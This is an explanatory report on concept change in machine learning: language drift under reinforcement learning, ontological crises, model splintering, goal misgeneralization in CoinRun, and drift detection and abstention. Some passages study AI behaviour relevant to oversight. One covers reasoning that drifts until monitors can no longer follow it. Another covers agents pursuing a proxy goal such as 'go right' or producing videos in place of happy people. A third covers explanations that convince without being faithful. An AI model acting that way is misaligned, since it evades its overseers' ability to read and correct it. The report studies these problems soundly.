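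Using the old embedding model for both questions and documents keeps their vectors comparable, but the model still represents words by their old meanings. Someone who searches for "fish farming" in its dating sense might get advice on ponds. Modern embedding models take surrounding words into account, so this error is less likely with a full question than with a single expression.

### When a model's own wording drifts

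A model's own language can also drift from ordinary usage during training. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study this in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the kind of output that led to correct answers more likely. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the reasoning can take any form that leads to a correct one.

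Let P(·|x) be the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write in response to a prompt x, and π(·|x) the model's distribution. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as

LD(π) = E[D(P(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))]

where E is the average over prompts that people write and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P ln(P/π) over all possible outputs. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows without limit as the model's probability for something people do write approaches zero.

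Sullivan and Koller prove that reinforcement learning of this kind sets no upper limit on drift, while supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of worked solutions, does set one. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the best reward a model can reach. This last result may not involve wording at all, because drift can rise just because a model's answers become more certain. Suppose people answer a two-choice problem correctly 60% of the time. A model that reasons in exactly the same words has a drift of about 1.18 if it is right 99% of the time, and 2.09 if it is right 99.9% of the time. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers, but still count it as language drift.

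Their experiments test wording more directly. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, five times with each method. Three other models were then given growing portions of the reasoning, without the question, and predicted the answer it would reach. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, with summary scores of −0.24 and −0.17 (negative values mean reinforcement learning did worse). The difference persisted between versions with similar accuracy. Qwen, which scored 0.02, could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. The researchers infer that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour. The support for this is modest, because they tested only three models, each with at most 1.5 billion parameters, on one set of problems.

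Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma also became worse at following each other's reasoning after reinforcement learning, so the copies had drifted in different directions. This matters for safety because developers check what a model is doing by reading its reasoning or having another model read it.

A model can use unusual wording even though its categories haven't changed. Suppose people write "total" in 90% of solutions and "sum" in 10%, and a model reverses the proportions. Its drift on that choice is about 1.76, yet both words still refer to the same number. Sullivan and Koller give a real example from Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. The categories of owner and merging haven't changed.

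Another of their examples may be a real change of reference. After reinforcement learning, a Llama model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which they interpreted as a shift in what the model's terms refer to. A single case like this could also be an ordinary mistake. To tell the two apart, a researcher could collect many problems where the model uses the same term and check whether one new definition consistently explains its calculations better than the usual one.

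## Agents whose own model of the world changes

In most of the cases described so far, people or circumstances changed a category while the system kept the old version. A system could also create the mismatch itself, by learning a better description of the world than the one its designers used when they wrote its goal. This case is largely theoretical, studied mainly through mathematical models, thought experiments and tests in simple settings such as a video game.

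In this literature, an agent is a program that chooses actions to reach a goal. Its designers can express the goal as a utility function, which gives a number to every state the world could be in, and the agent picks actions that lead to states with high numbers. If the agent replaces its list of possible states with a better one, the function has no numbers for the new states. Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this problem an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

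De Blanc describes an agent that starts with classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The region is as warm as before and the designers still want the same thing, but the agent can't work out how good a state is until something translates the goal into the terms of the new model.

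Designers can avoid the crisis by defining the goal only in terms of the agent's sensor readings, because the set of possible readings stays the same whatever the agent learns about their causes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, works this way by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

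### A map from the new states to the old

Call the old set of states O1 and the new set O2. The utility function U gives a number to each state in O1. De Blanc looks for a map φ that runs backwards, from O2 to O1, and so finds an old counterpart for each new state x. The new utility function is then

U′(x) = U(φ(x))

The map can also match a new state x to several old states, each with a probability, and U′(x) is then the probability-weighted average of their utilities.

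φ maps new states to old ones, so it avoids the difficulty that the mapping tables for financial vocabularies had with split categories. If one old state splits in two, both halves take the old value. This may be wrong, since the designers might have valued the halves differently if they had known about them.

To choose φ, de Blanc compares how the two models behave. Each model has a table T(m) for every action m, with the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a table A with the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A second map, ψ, runs from old states to new ones. (De Blanc writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse.) Take a new state, find its old counterpart with φ, look up what action m leads to in the old model, and translate the result back with ψ. A good pair of maps gives roughly what the new model predicts directly:

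ψ T1(m) φ ≈ T2(m)

The same should hold in the other direction, φ T2(m) ψ ≈ T1(m), and the sensor readings should also agree, so that A1 φ ≈ A2 and A2 ψ ≈ A1. These conditions rarely hold exactly, so a search program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure each part.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor, which has four cells in the old model and five in the new one. The agent can step left or right, and its sensors show whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The search can get stuck on a poor map, so de Blanc ran it ten times from random starting points and kept the best result. The last column of the table, added for this report, uses the same map for a different goal, in which the four old cells are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

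| New cell | Old counterpart | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each step right adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

For the original goal, the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The result is worse for the graded goal. The old values rose in equal steps, but the new ones rise by 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. An agent with these values would rather be in cell 2 for certain (worth 1) than take an even chance of cell 1 or cell 3 (worth 0.75 on average). With five evenly spaced values, the two options would be worth the same. The map carries over the old numbers without any information about why the designers chose them.

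De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, works only for models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computation for large models.

### When a stopped heart meant death

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives a higher-stakes example. Before the 20th century, people defined death as the heart stopping. That was easy to check, and everything else about death, such as permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain, followed from it. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police system with the old definition would count each stopped heart as a death and arrest heart transplant surgeons.

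We can apply de Blanc's method to a small version of this example. The old model has two states, "alive" (worth 1) and "dead" (worth 0). Living people have a pulse and dead people don't, and the agent can't move anyone from one state to the other. The new model adds a third state, "stopped but revivable", in which patients have no pulse. If the agent treats them, nine in ten live, and if it waits, they all die.

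| How to match the new state | Old counterpart | Value |
|---|---|---|
| By present appearance | Dead | 0 |
| By what follows waiting | Dead | 0 |
| By what follows treatment | Alive, with probability 0.9 | 0.9 |
| By all three, as de Blanc's method does | Alive, with probability 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under the first answer, every transplant counts as a killing, as in the police example. The third is sensible in an operating theatre but not on a mountainside without a defibrillator, where the same patient will die. The right value depends on whether treatment will follow, which there was no reason to record in the old model.

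The fourth answer is the least defensible. The method must assign a single probability of "alive" to fit all three comparisons, and the best compromise is the average of 0, 0 and 0.9, which is 0.3. If the agent gains another action that makes no difference to the patient, such as changing the sheets, a fourth comparison adds another 0 to the average, and the value of a revivable patient drops to 0.225. No designer would want the worth of a life to depend on how many irrelevant actions the agent can take. Although de Blanc's criterion works reasonably well for a corridor, it measures whether two models behave alike, which is a poor guide to what people value.

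### Features that come apart

Stuart Armstrong, one of Franklin's co-authors, has developed a broader account of the problem, which he calls "model splintering". It occurs when features that used to appear together stop doing so, and the old label no longer fits well. In the example of death, the features are a stopped heart, lasting unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Franklin and colleagues argue that every concept outside mathematics refers to a bundle of correlated features, and that any such concept can splinter.

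A goal splinters when several new goals match the old one in every situation it was meant for but conflict with each other in new situations. For example, "keep hearts beating" and "keep brains alive" would have called for much the same actions in 1850, but they lead to opposite decisions about a transplant.

Armstrong uses "concept extrapolation" to mean extending a concept past such a break while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. A concept may have one obvious successor or several. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview by the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan, Armstrong says the everyday idea of temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity and the sensation of heat that neuroscientists study. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor in physics, although the prediction that a stone will sink in a pond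 has survived.

De Blanc's method produces a single map. Armstrong instead proposes that the agent first generate several candidate goals, then choose among them or combine them. He considers generating the candidates the harder stage, because choosing among them doesn't help if none of them is the right goal.

Unlabelled data can help with this stage. In a simple test, a program learns to sort pictures that show the same digit twice, one above the other. Two zeros have the label "zero", and two ones have the label "one". The labels fit a rule about the top digit, one about the bottom digit or one about a single curve in a corner. If the program then receives unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it can detect that the top and bottom digits vary separately and so need separate candidate rules. Pictures in which the left and right halves of a digit differed would suggest other candidates.

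### A cautious mixture of goals

Armstrong's usual example is an AI system that learns its goal from videos of happy people. The designers want happy people. But "produce videos of happy people" fits the training data just as well, or better, and a powerful system with that goal could fill the world with videos. If R1 is the number of happy people and R2 the number of videos, the system could ask its designers which one they meant. Armstrong told AXRP that asking is only a stopgap for current systems. Another option is for the system to pursue a cautious mixture, such as

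log R1 + log R2

Because of the logarithm, each further gain in the same goal adds less to the total, and the total falls without limit as the value of any candidate goal approaches zero. For example, suppose the system has a budget of 1,000,000, and making a person happy costs 1,000 while making a video costs 1.

| What the system maximises | Happy people | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1,000 | 0 |
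| R2 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| R1 + R2 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| log R1 + log R2 | 500 | 500,000 |

A plain sum doesn't protect the designers, because videos take fewer resources to produce than happy people, so the system produces only videos. The sum of logarithms splits the resources equally between the two, however much each takes to produce. Counting videos in thousands instead of singly doesn't change the split, since a change of unit only adds a constant to the total. The designers get many unwanted videos, but they also get half the happy people they could have had, which is far better than none.

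The protection weakens as the list of candidates grows. If ten candidates split the same budget equally and only one is right, the right one gets a tenth and the system makes 100 people happy. Armstrong is probably right that generating good candidates matters most, but leaving out bad ones matters too, because each takes a share of the budget.

Filan raised a related objection on AXRP. One possible extension of a goal reverses it when some irrelevant feature of the world changes. For example, he might want a high bank balance until the Bitcoin blockchain, the growing public record of Bitcoin transactions, reaches a certain length, and a low balance afterwards. All his past behaviour fits both this goal and the goal of always having a high balance. Once the blockchain reaches that length, the two goals have nothing in common for a mixture of them to preserve.

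In the example above, the reversed goal would be to have as few happy people as possible, scored as 1,000 − R1. The sum of the two scores is always 1,000, so a system maximizing it would rank all outcomes equally. The sum of their logarithms is highest at 500 happy people, so a system maximizing that would deliberately leave 500 people unhappy.

Armstrong conceded that the mixture is "more a placeholder than a full method" and that it fails for directly opposed goals. He would exclude unexplained reversals because they make a goal more complicated, nothing else in human values behaves that way, and people would say, if asked, that they don't want their values to flip. These are good reasons to ignore the blockchain, but they make the method's safety depend mostly on the rule for admitting candidates, which Armstrong has only sketched.

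### The coin and the right-hand wall

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach in a video game of the same name. A character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. In training, the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere.

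The researchers used ACE, a proprietary algorithm from their company, Aligned AI. It collected images from 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and compared them with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It then produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two goals. For another, a person looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the correct goal. The researchers tested agents on 50,000 levels.

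| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, a person chooses the goal | 71.70% |

The standard agent did little better than one that simply heads right, and in one level it kept jumping against the far wall with the coin in view behind it. The cautious mixture improved on this without any human help. This is limited evidence about the harder cases, though, because an agent in this game can usually collect the coin and then go right, so the two goals hardly conflict.

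The comparison also isn't quite even, because the agent with the chosen goal trained for 100,000 more steps than the standard agent, all in the new levels. This is little compared with the 200 million steps of the original training, but a fairer test would have given the standard agent the same extra training with "go right" as its goal. The researchers were also testing their own company's product.

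A simpler remedy in the same game was to vary the coin's position during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins throughout the level. A developer who can foresee which features will stop occurring together should probably do this first. It wouldn't have helped a Victorian designer, who had no examples of people recovering after their hearts had stopped.

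### Whether the map exists

Both approaches assume that the old concept has a counterpart in the new model, but it may have none, or several that fit equally well. De Blanc's criterion can't always distinguish between them. For example, an agent might value an original painting at 1 and a perfect copy at 0. If the two look the same and respond to every action in the same way, a map that swaps them scores as well as one that doesn't, and the agent may end up guarding the copy instead of the original.

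Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a translation is certain to exist. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X1 and X2, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for the whole connection between X1 and X2, so that anyone who knows the variable learns nothing more about one observation from the other. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if she could also work hers out from X1 alone and from X2 alone.

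Temperature meets this condition for two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium, because either part is enough to determine it, and once it is known, the details of one part give no further information about the other. The condition is necessary because Bob might use X1 itself as his hidden variable, and if Alice's concept couldn't be recovered from X1, it would have no counterpart in his model. If the conditions hold only approximately, the result also holds approximately.

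If Alice's model is the old one and Bob's is the new one, this theorem gives conditions under which φ must exist. "Alive" once met them fairly well, since either a pulse or a response to a voice was enough to show that a patient was alive. But the theorem requires both models to make the same predictions about the relevant observations, and the old model rules out a patient who has no pulse today and talks tomorrow. The guarantee therefore covers a new theory that explains the same observations differently, but not one that predicts things the old theory ruled out, which is the kind of change most likely to disrupt a goal. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that some sets of observations have no variable of this kind.

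*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a related definition of a translation between two models of what a person believes. The translation must map every set of values that the first model allows to a set that the second allows. This condition provides a way to check a proposed translation, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

### An agent that never changes its terms

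A well-designed agent might never have an ontological crisis. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior that gives a probability to every world it can describe. Evidence changes these probabilities but not the terms of the description, so a utility function defined in those terms always applies and never needs translating. But when the terms are too crude for what the agent observes, its predictions get worse, or it builds a clumsy imitation of a better theory out of the old terms.

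De Blanc suggests a similar approach for practical use, in which the designers give the agent a range of possible ontologies, with a probability for each, and translate the utility function into all of them before switching the agent on. The agent would then have no ontological crisis later, as long as the range included the ontology it needed. The designers would still face the translation problem, but they would face it in advance.

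An agent's goal can be defined in every situation and still be wrong in some of them. A hospital agent that classifies patients only as "alive" or "dead", based on whether they have a pulse, can describe a resuscitation as a patient dying and coming back to life. It can still calculate its utility, but it would count every transplant as a death. It would have no sign that something unusual had happened and that it should ask its designers. Armstrong told AXRP that he wants an agent to extend its values in a way that looks Bayesian in retrospect, without needing the full list of possibilities at the start.

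### Splintering and distribution shift

Splintering might just be a new name for distribution shift, which is any difference between training data and later data, including covariate shift and concept drift. Franklin and colleagues partly agree, saying that splintering can be seen as a variation of distribution shift. When Filan asked whether visiting an unfamiliar place would count, Armstrong described a continuum from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to the replacement of a whole ontology.

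The CoinRun experiment supports the sceptics. Moving the coin revealed that the standard agent had learned the wrong goal. This was an ordinary distribution shift, and the agent didn't acquire a better description of its world. The best experimental evidence here for concept extrapolation therefore comes from the milder end of Armstrong's continuum.

Distinguishing a change in the agent's surroundings from a change in its model is still useful in practice, because the two need different monitoring. Designers can watch for unfamiliar inputs when the surroundings change, but the model may change while the inputs stay the same, so designers would have to watch the learning process for new distinctions that affect the goal.

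Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that the meaning of a concept can split in a way that statistics don't capture. Designers might train a system to be "transparent" when that means explaining its reasoning clearly. If the system becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer, "transparent" could mean either clear or faithful to its actual reasoning. "Consent" could split in the same way if users come to trust an assistant so much that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. Spizzirri concludes that retraining on new preferences won't help, because people will express those preferences in the old vocabulary.

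The examples are good, but they don't support that conclusion. People distinguished honest explanations from merely convincing ones long before AI, and courts already set aside agreements obtained through undue influence. The training data merged ideas that the designers could already have separated, which is splintering in Armstrong's sense. Once someone notices the distinction, raters can answer two questions instead of one. For consent, they could judge separately whether the user agreed and whether the assistant had manipulated the user. Transparency is harder, because a rater who sees only the explanation can't tell whether it is faithful, and collecting more answers from the same raters wouldn't change that.

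## Detecting a changed category and updating the system

A team can monitor a classifier's inputs, outputs or errors. Errors are the most direct evidence that a category has changed, but counting them requires labels made under the current definition, which are often late or missing. Many monitoring tools therefore work without labels, which limits the changes they can detect.

### The limit of input monitoring

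Consider two possible weeks on the platform with the message filter. The same kinds of message arrive in the same proportions in both, so P(X) is identical. In one week the old definition of a violation still applies. In the other, the moderators have adopted the narrower one, so P(Y|X) is different. A monitor that receives only the messages has nothing to tell the two weeks apart, so

P(alarm | new rule) = P(alarm | old rule)

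The right-hand side is the monitor's false alarm rate. If the monitor raises an alarm on 1% of days under the old rule, it will do the same under the new rule. The team would wait 100 days on average for an alarm, and the change in the rule would not have caused it.

A larger sample or a better statistical test doesn't change this equation. Monitoring the filter's scores, for instance with the population stability index, doesn't help either, because a fixed program calculates them from the messages. *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*, a survey by Alencar, Cassales and colleagues (2026), accordingly classifies a change in P(Y|X) alone as "unobservable" without labels.

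### Assumptions in place of labels

Without labels, a monitor can detect a changed category only if its developers assume some link between the inputs and the right answers. One such assumption is label shift, in which the share of each category may change but P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each category, does not. Suppose 80% of patients with influenza have a fever, compared with 10% of other patients, and these rates stay the same. If the share of all patients with a fever rises from 17% to 24%, a clinic can infer without diagnosing anyone that the share with influenza has risen from 10% to 20%.

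The calculation assumes that influenza patients have symptoms at the same rates as before. If the clinic starts to count only laboratory-confirmed cases, more or fewer than 80% of its recorded influenza patients may have a fever, which would make the estimate wrong. The assumption is therefore least reliable when the definition of the category has changed.

Other methods rely on a change affecting the inputs that are hard to classify. Margin Density Drift Detection, one of the methods in the survey, counts inputs in the region where the classifier's confidence is lowest. This can work when a new kind of thing falls between two familiar categories. It fails for the message filter because the rule change doesn't affect the filter's confidence about the flagged messages.

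When an organization maintains a category and publishes its revisions, as with stock market sectors, reading the announcements takes less work and is more reliable than inferring a revision from statistics.

### What input tests can catch

Many changes do alter the inputs, as the Boston hospital's switch to ICD-10 did, and an input test can reveal them the same day. Speed matters in medicine because confirming a diagnosis may require following a patient for years and paying for extra tests, as Jones and Farrow (2025) point out in *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift in deployed machine learning medical diagnostics*.

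Some input tests use classifiers. The Discriminative Drift Detector, or D3, labels the older inputs in a window "old" and the rest "new", then trains a model to tell them apart. An AUC near 0.5 means the two groups look alike, while a high AUC means the inputs have changed. For the message filter, the AUC would stay near 0.5 after the rule change.

Inputs can change without making decisions worse. *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning* (Bruin, 2025) tested monitors on eight years of Amazon reviews, using the vectors that a recommendation model calculates from its inputs. Monitors that measured distances between individual vectors raised alarms an average of 87 days before performance dropped. Those that compared whole distributions of vectors often raised alarms only after the drop, but gave fewer false alarms.

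An 87-day lead would be valuable if the team could trust the alarm. But a monitor that raises many false alarms will often raise one some weeks before a drop in performance, even if the two are unconnected. Bruin also cites work by Chen and colleagues in which even large shifts in the inputs had little effect on performance. An alarm from an input test is therefore a good reason to label a sample of recent cases before deciding whether to replace the model.

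### Counting errors

With current labels, a team can watch the error rate directly. Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced a simple way to do this, the Drift Detection Method, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). After each labelled example, the method calculates the share of examples that the classifier has got wrong so far, p, and its standard deviation:

s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of examples, and s measures how far p is likely to stray from the true error rate by chance. While the category is stable, p should settle and s should shrink. The method stores the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3s_min. The developers then train a new model on the examples that arrived between the warning and the signal. If the error rate falls back after a warning,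 the method treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose the message filter has processed 10,000 labelled messages under the old rule with an error rate of 3.6%. Then p_min is 0.036, s_min is about 0.0019 and the drift level is about 0.0416. Under the narrower rule, the filter gets 10.8% of new messages wrong. After 540 new messages, the overall error rate p has risen to 0.0397 and s is still about 0.0019, so their sum reaches the drift level.

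This method works only if the new labels follow the new rule. If annotators keep applying the old one, the error rate stays at 3.6% and the method signals drift only by chance. It also misses a new rule that lowers the error rate, because it responds only to increases.

A long stable history also slows the method, because p averages over all the examples so far. With 1,000 earlier messages instead of 10,000, it would signal after about 190 new ones, and with 100,000, after about 1,660.

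Gama and colleagues tested the method with three types of classifier on artificial data in which they controlled when the category changed. The benefit varied widely. On a task of classifying objects by size, colour and shape, a neural network's final error rate was 35.1% without the method and 0.2% with it. Retraining from scratch on recent examples doesn't help a model that can't represent the new category. On another task, a perceptron (a simpler model that draws a straight boundary) had an error rate of 38.4% without the method and 38.6% with it.

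They also used records from an Australian electricity market, where the classifier had to predict whether the price would be above or below its recent average. A decision tree trained on the period the method selected had an error rate of 10.4% on the final day, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the data. The researchers then used the test answers to look for the best of 134 starting dates, and none gave an error rate below 10.4%.

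### Choosing which examples to compare

The Drift Detection Method is slow to detect a change after a long stable period because it combines old and new errors. Comparing recent errors with older ones is faster. In a fresh sample of 200 messages under the new rule, the filter would make about 22 errors, while the team would have expected about 7.

Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, automates such a comparison. It keeps a window of recent errors and splits it at different points into an older and a newer part. When the error rates of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it signals a change and drops the older part. The window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change, so the team doesn't have to choose its length in advance.

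Any comparison still depends on where the monitor splits the data. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) demonstrate this in *The Window Dilemma* with a measurement whose average rises steadily from 0 to 10. If the monitor splits the data in the middle, it compares averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, neither of which describes the start or the end. If it splits the data near the end, the newer part describes the latest state accurately, but the older part mixes almost everything that came before.

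Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that drift detection is "ill-posed" because people running a real system usually can't check whether an alarm was correct. Higher accuracy after an alarm doesn't show that it was correct, since retraining on newer data can help even if nothing changed at the moment of the alarm. They cite earlier evaluations in which detectors that raised more alarms tended to do better, up to a point, apparently because they triggered more retraining.

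Their own experiments on 11 data streams also give reason for caution about the electricity result. On data from the same market, a simple classifier called Naive Bayes was right 76.3% of the time on its own and 82.4% with the Drift Detection Method. But repeating the previous label, which involves learning nothing about electricity, was right 84.8% of the time.

The argument is convincing for statistical drift in general, but less so for a changed definition, because a team can verify that kind of alarm by asking a current annotator to relabel old cases or by checking whether the written rule has changed. An alarm that prompts these checks is useful even if scheduled retraining would give equally accurate predictions.

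### Late and missing labels

Most detectors that count errors are designed for correct labels that arrive immediately after the prediction, but sepsis labels can take two weeks and credit labels two years. Platforms also label only a small share of their messages. If the platform with the message filter labels one message in 100, the filter will have sorted 54,000 messages by the time the Drift Detection Method has the 540 labels it needs.

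Alencar and colleagues tested 16 detector configurations under these conditions. They generated seven kinds of artificial data stream, each with 100,000 examples and four abrupt changes. In one experiment, 99% of the labels were missing, and in another, every label arrived 10,000 examples late. The table shows the median number of changes, out of four, that two detectors found over 30 runs.

| Stream | Drift Detection Method, 99% of labels missing | ADWIN, 99% of labels missing | Drift Detection Method, labels late | ADWIN, labels late |
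|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal, functions 1–5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Agrawal, functions 6–10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| LED | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Mixed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Random RBF | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Sine | 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Waveform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Late labels mostly delayed detection, while missing labels often prevented it. On the Mixed stream with late labels, the Drift Detection Method typically signalled a change after 10,074 examples and ADWIN after 10,032. Labels from after the change only began to arrive after 10,000 examples, so the detectors needed 74 and 32 more. Faster labelling could therefore have shortened the delay far more than a faster detector.

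The figures for false alarms are harder to interpret. With 99% of the labels missing, the Drift Detection Method recorded a median of about 378 detections on the Mixed stream, and a detector based on the Wilcoxon rank-sum test recorded 2,492. Only about 1,000 labels were available, so the counts probably include repeated signals for the same alarm. The Wilcoxon detector also recorded 2,447 detections when the labels were late rather than missing. It found all four changes in every stream, but it signals too often to be much use for deciding when to retrain.

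STUDD, a detector that needs no labels, trains a second model to imitate the classifier and monitors the two for growing disagreement. With 99% of the labels missing, it found none of the changes in any stream. This failure is expected for at least some streams. In the Sine and Mixed streams that Gama and colleagues describe, the input distribution stays the same and only the correct answers are reversed, so no detector could find the change from the inputs.

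Late labels can also make retraining less effective. In a smaller demonstration by Alencar and colleagues, a model that restarted after each alarm was right 81.12% of the time with immediate labels and 66.33% with late ones. One reason is that the first labels to arrive after a change belong to examples from before it, so a restarted model can begin by relearning the old category.

After a team rewrites a category's definition, an annotator may label an old message under the new definition, so the message's date doesn't show which definition the label follows. The team needs to record the definition's version with each label, as users of a financial vocabulary record the vocabulary's version with their data.

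### Refusing to decide about unfamiliar programs

A classifier can abstain by passing an input to a person or another procedure, usually because the input looks too different from the training data. Malware detection is a good test of this approach. The idea of a harmful program is fairly stable, but attackers keep changing what such programs look like, so the set of programs that count as malware keeps growing.

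Many early evaluations hid this problem by splitting programs into training and test sets at random, so a detector could be trained on malware from 2016 and tested on malware from 2014. In 2019, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed a stricter procedure called TESSERACT. It requires every training program to be older than every test program, and the test set to contain a realistic share of malware. Harmful and harmless programs must also come from the same period, because otherwise a detector can score well by telling old programs from new ones. When the researchers applied these rules to about 129,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, published detectors did considerably worse than their original evaluations had suggested.

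In 2017, Jordaney and colleagues had introduced Transcend, a system that decides which of a malware detector's answers to reject. It uses a conformal score, which measures how typical a new program is of the class that the detector has assigned to it. The calculation starts with a measure of strangeness, such as a program's distance from known members of the class. Let a be the strangeness of the new program and a_1 to a_n the strangeness of n known members. A common version of the score is

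score = (1 + number of known members with a_i ≥ a) / (n + 1)

For example, suppose a detector classifies a new program as malware, and the comparison set contains 99 known malware programs. If 4 of them are at least as strange as the new program, the new program's score is (1 + 4)/(99 + 1), or 0.05. This is below a threshold of 0.1, so the system would reject the malware label and send the program to an analyst.

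The same program might score 0.01 as a harmless program, which would make it a poor match for both classes, even though malware is the better match. Conformal scores can be low for every class at once, but an ordinary classifier has to divide its confidence between the classes it knows, so it could report near certainty that the program is malware.

As long as new malware resembles the comparison set, a threshold of 0.1 rejects about a tenth of genuine malware. If the system rejects a much larger share, the malware has probably changed. The calculation then can't guarantee a low error rate among the programs the system still accepts, because it assumes that resemblance. In practice, developers choose a separate threshold for each class by weighing how many answers it would reject against how many errors would remain.

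Transcend's original procedure required a lot of computation because it calculated the strangeness of each training example by retraining the detector without that example. In 2022, Barbero and colleagues described versions that avoid most of this retraining by setting aside part of the training data for comparison.

In 2025, Jones and Farrow tested a simpler form of rejection on medical data. Their program learned a boundary around the measurements of breast tumour samples and treated anything outside it as unfamiliar. They then simulated patients whose cell nuclei were slightly larger or smaller than any in the original data, and added increasing amounts of random variation. Of 10,000 simulated patients at each level of variation, the program wrongly accepted 27, 486 and 851 as familiar, which is fewer than 9% even at the highest level. But these patients were unusual by design, and the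 experiment included no diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether rejecting them would have prevented mistakes.

Abstention is better suited to malware detection, where new kinds of malware often look unfamiliar, than to the message filter. The 1,000 messages wrongly flagged after the rule change look exactly like messages the filter has always flagged, so their conformal scores don't change. Errors of this kind will go unnoticed unless someone reviews a random sample of ordinary cases as well as the rejected ones.

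Abstention also depends on having enough people to review the rejected cases. Suppose an app store receives 10,000 programs a day, its detector normally rejects 5% of them, and its analysts can check 600 a day. The analysts can handle the usual 500 rejections. If a wave of unfamiliar programs raises the share to 15%, the queue grows by 900 programs a day, and the store has to delay them, accept the detector's answers or hire more analysts.

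### Choosing an update

Abstention can limit the damage while a team decides what to do about the model. The main options have different requirements, and each can make the problem worse.

| Update | What it needs | Main cost | When it makes things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on recent data | Enough recent labels under the current rule | Labelling, computing, and forgetting older or rarer categories | The recent labels are corrupted, or the change is temporary |
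| Relabel old data | Records detailed enough to apply the new rule | Annotators' time | The world changed but the rule didn't |
| Abstain on unfamiliar inputs | People or another procedure to take over those cases | Review time and slower decisions | Reviewers are overwhelmed or less accurate than the model |
| Withdraw the system | A workable alternative | Loss of the system's correct decisions | The alternative is worse than the outdated system |

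Some systems may not need retraining. A classifier that reads the policy may need only an updated policy, and a language model can retrieve the current definition. If a model still ranks cases well, a team can also correct its probabilities. By labelling 200 flagged messages under the new rule, the moderators could estimate that about 50% are violations, give or take 7 percentage points, and replace the filter's outdated figure of 90%. The correction wouldn't help the filter tell permitted messages from banned ones.

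### Retraining and forgetting

Retraining works best when recent labels are plentiful and accurate. In *Robust Concept Drift Handling for Industrial Applications*, Trat (2026) combined several drift detectors and several models in an adaptive method and tested it on two prediction tasks. Its largest error reductions compared with simpler approaches were 43.85% for the duration of steps in a metal forging company and 60.82% for furniture delivery times. Both tasks are easier to label than content moderation, because a company can record how long a step or delivery took without interpreting a policy.

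A team also has to decide how much old data to keep. Gower-Winter and colleagues explain that adding the newest examples lets a model learn recent changes, while dropping the oldest ones removes outdated information but may also remove useful information. In their tests, conventional methods that train on a whole batch of data often did better than methods designed to detect and adapt to drift. A team that can retrain regularly may therefore gain little accuracy from a drift detector. This finding is limited to data streams where labels are readily available, so it doesn't apply to a hospital that has to wait for diagnoses or seek approval for each new version.

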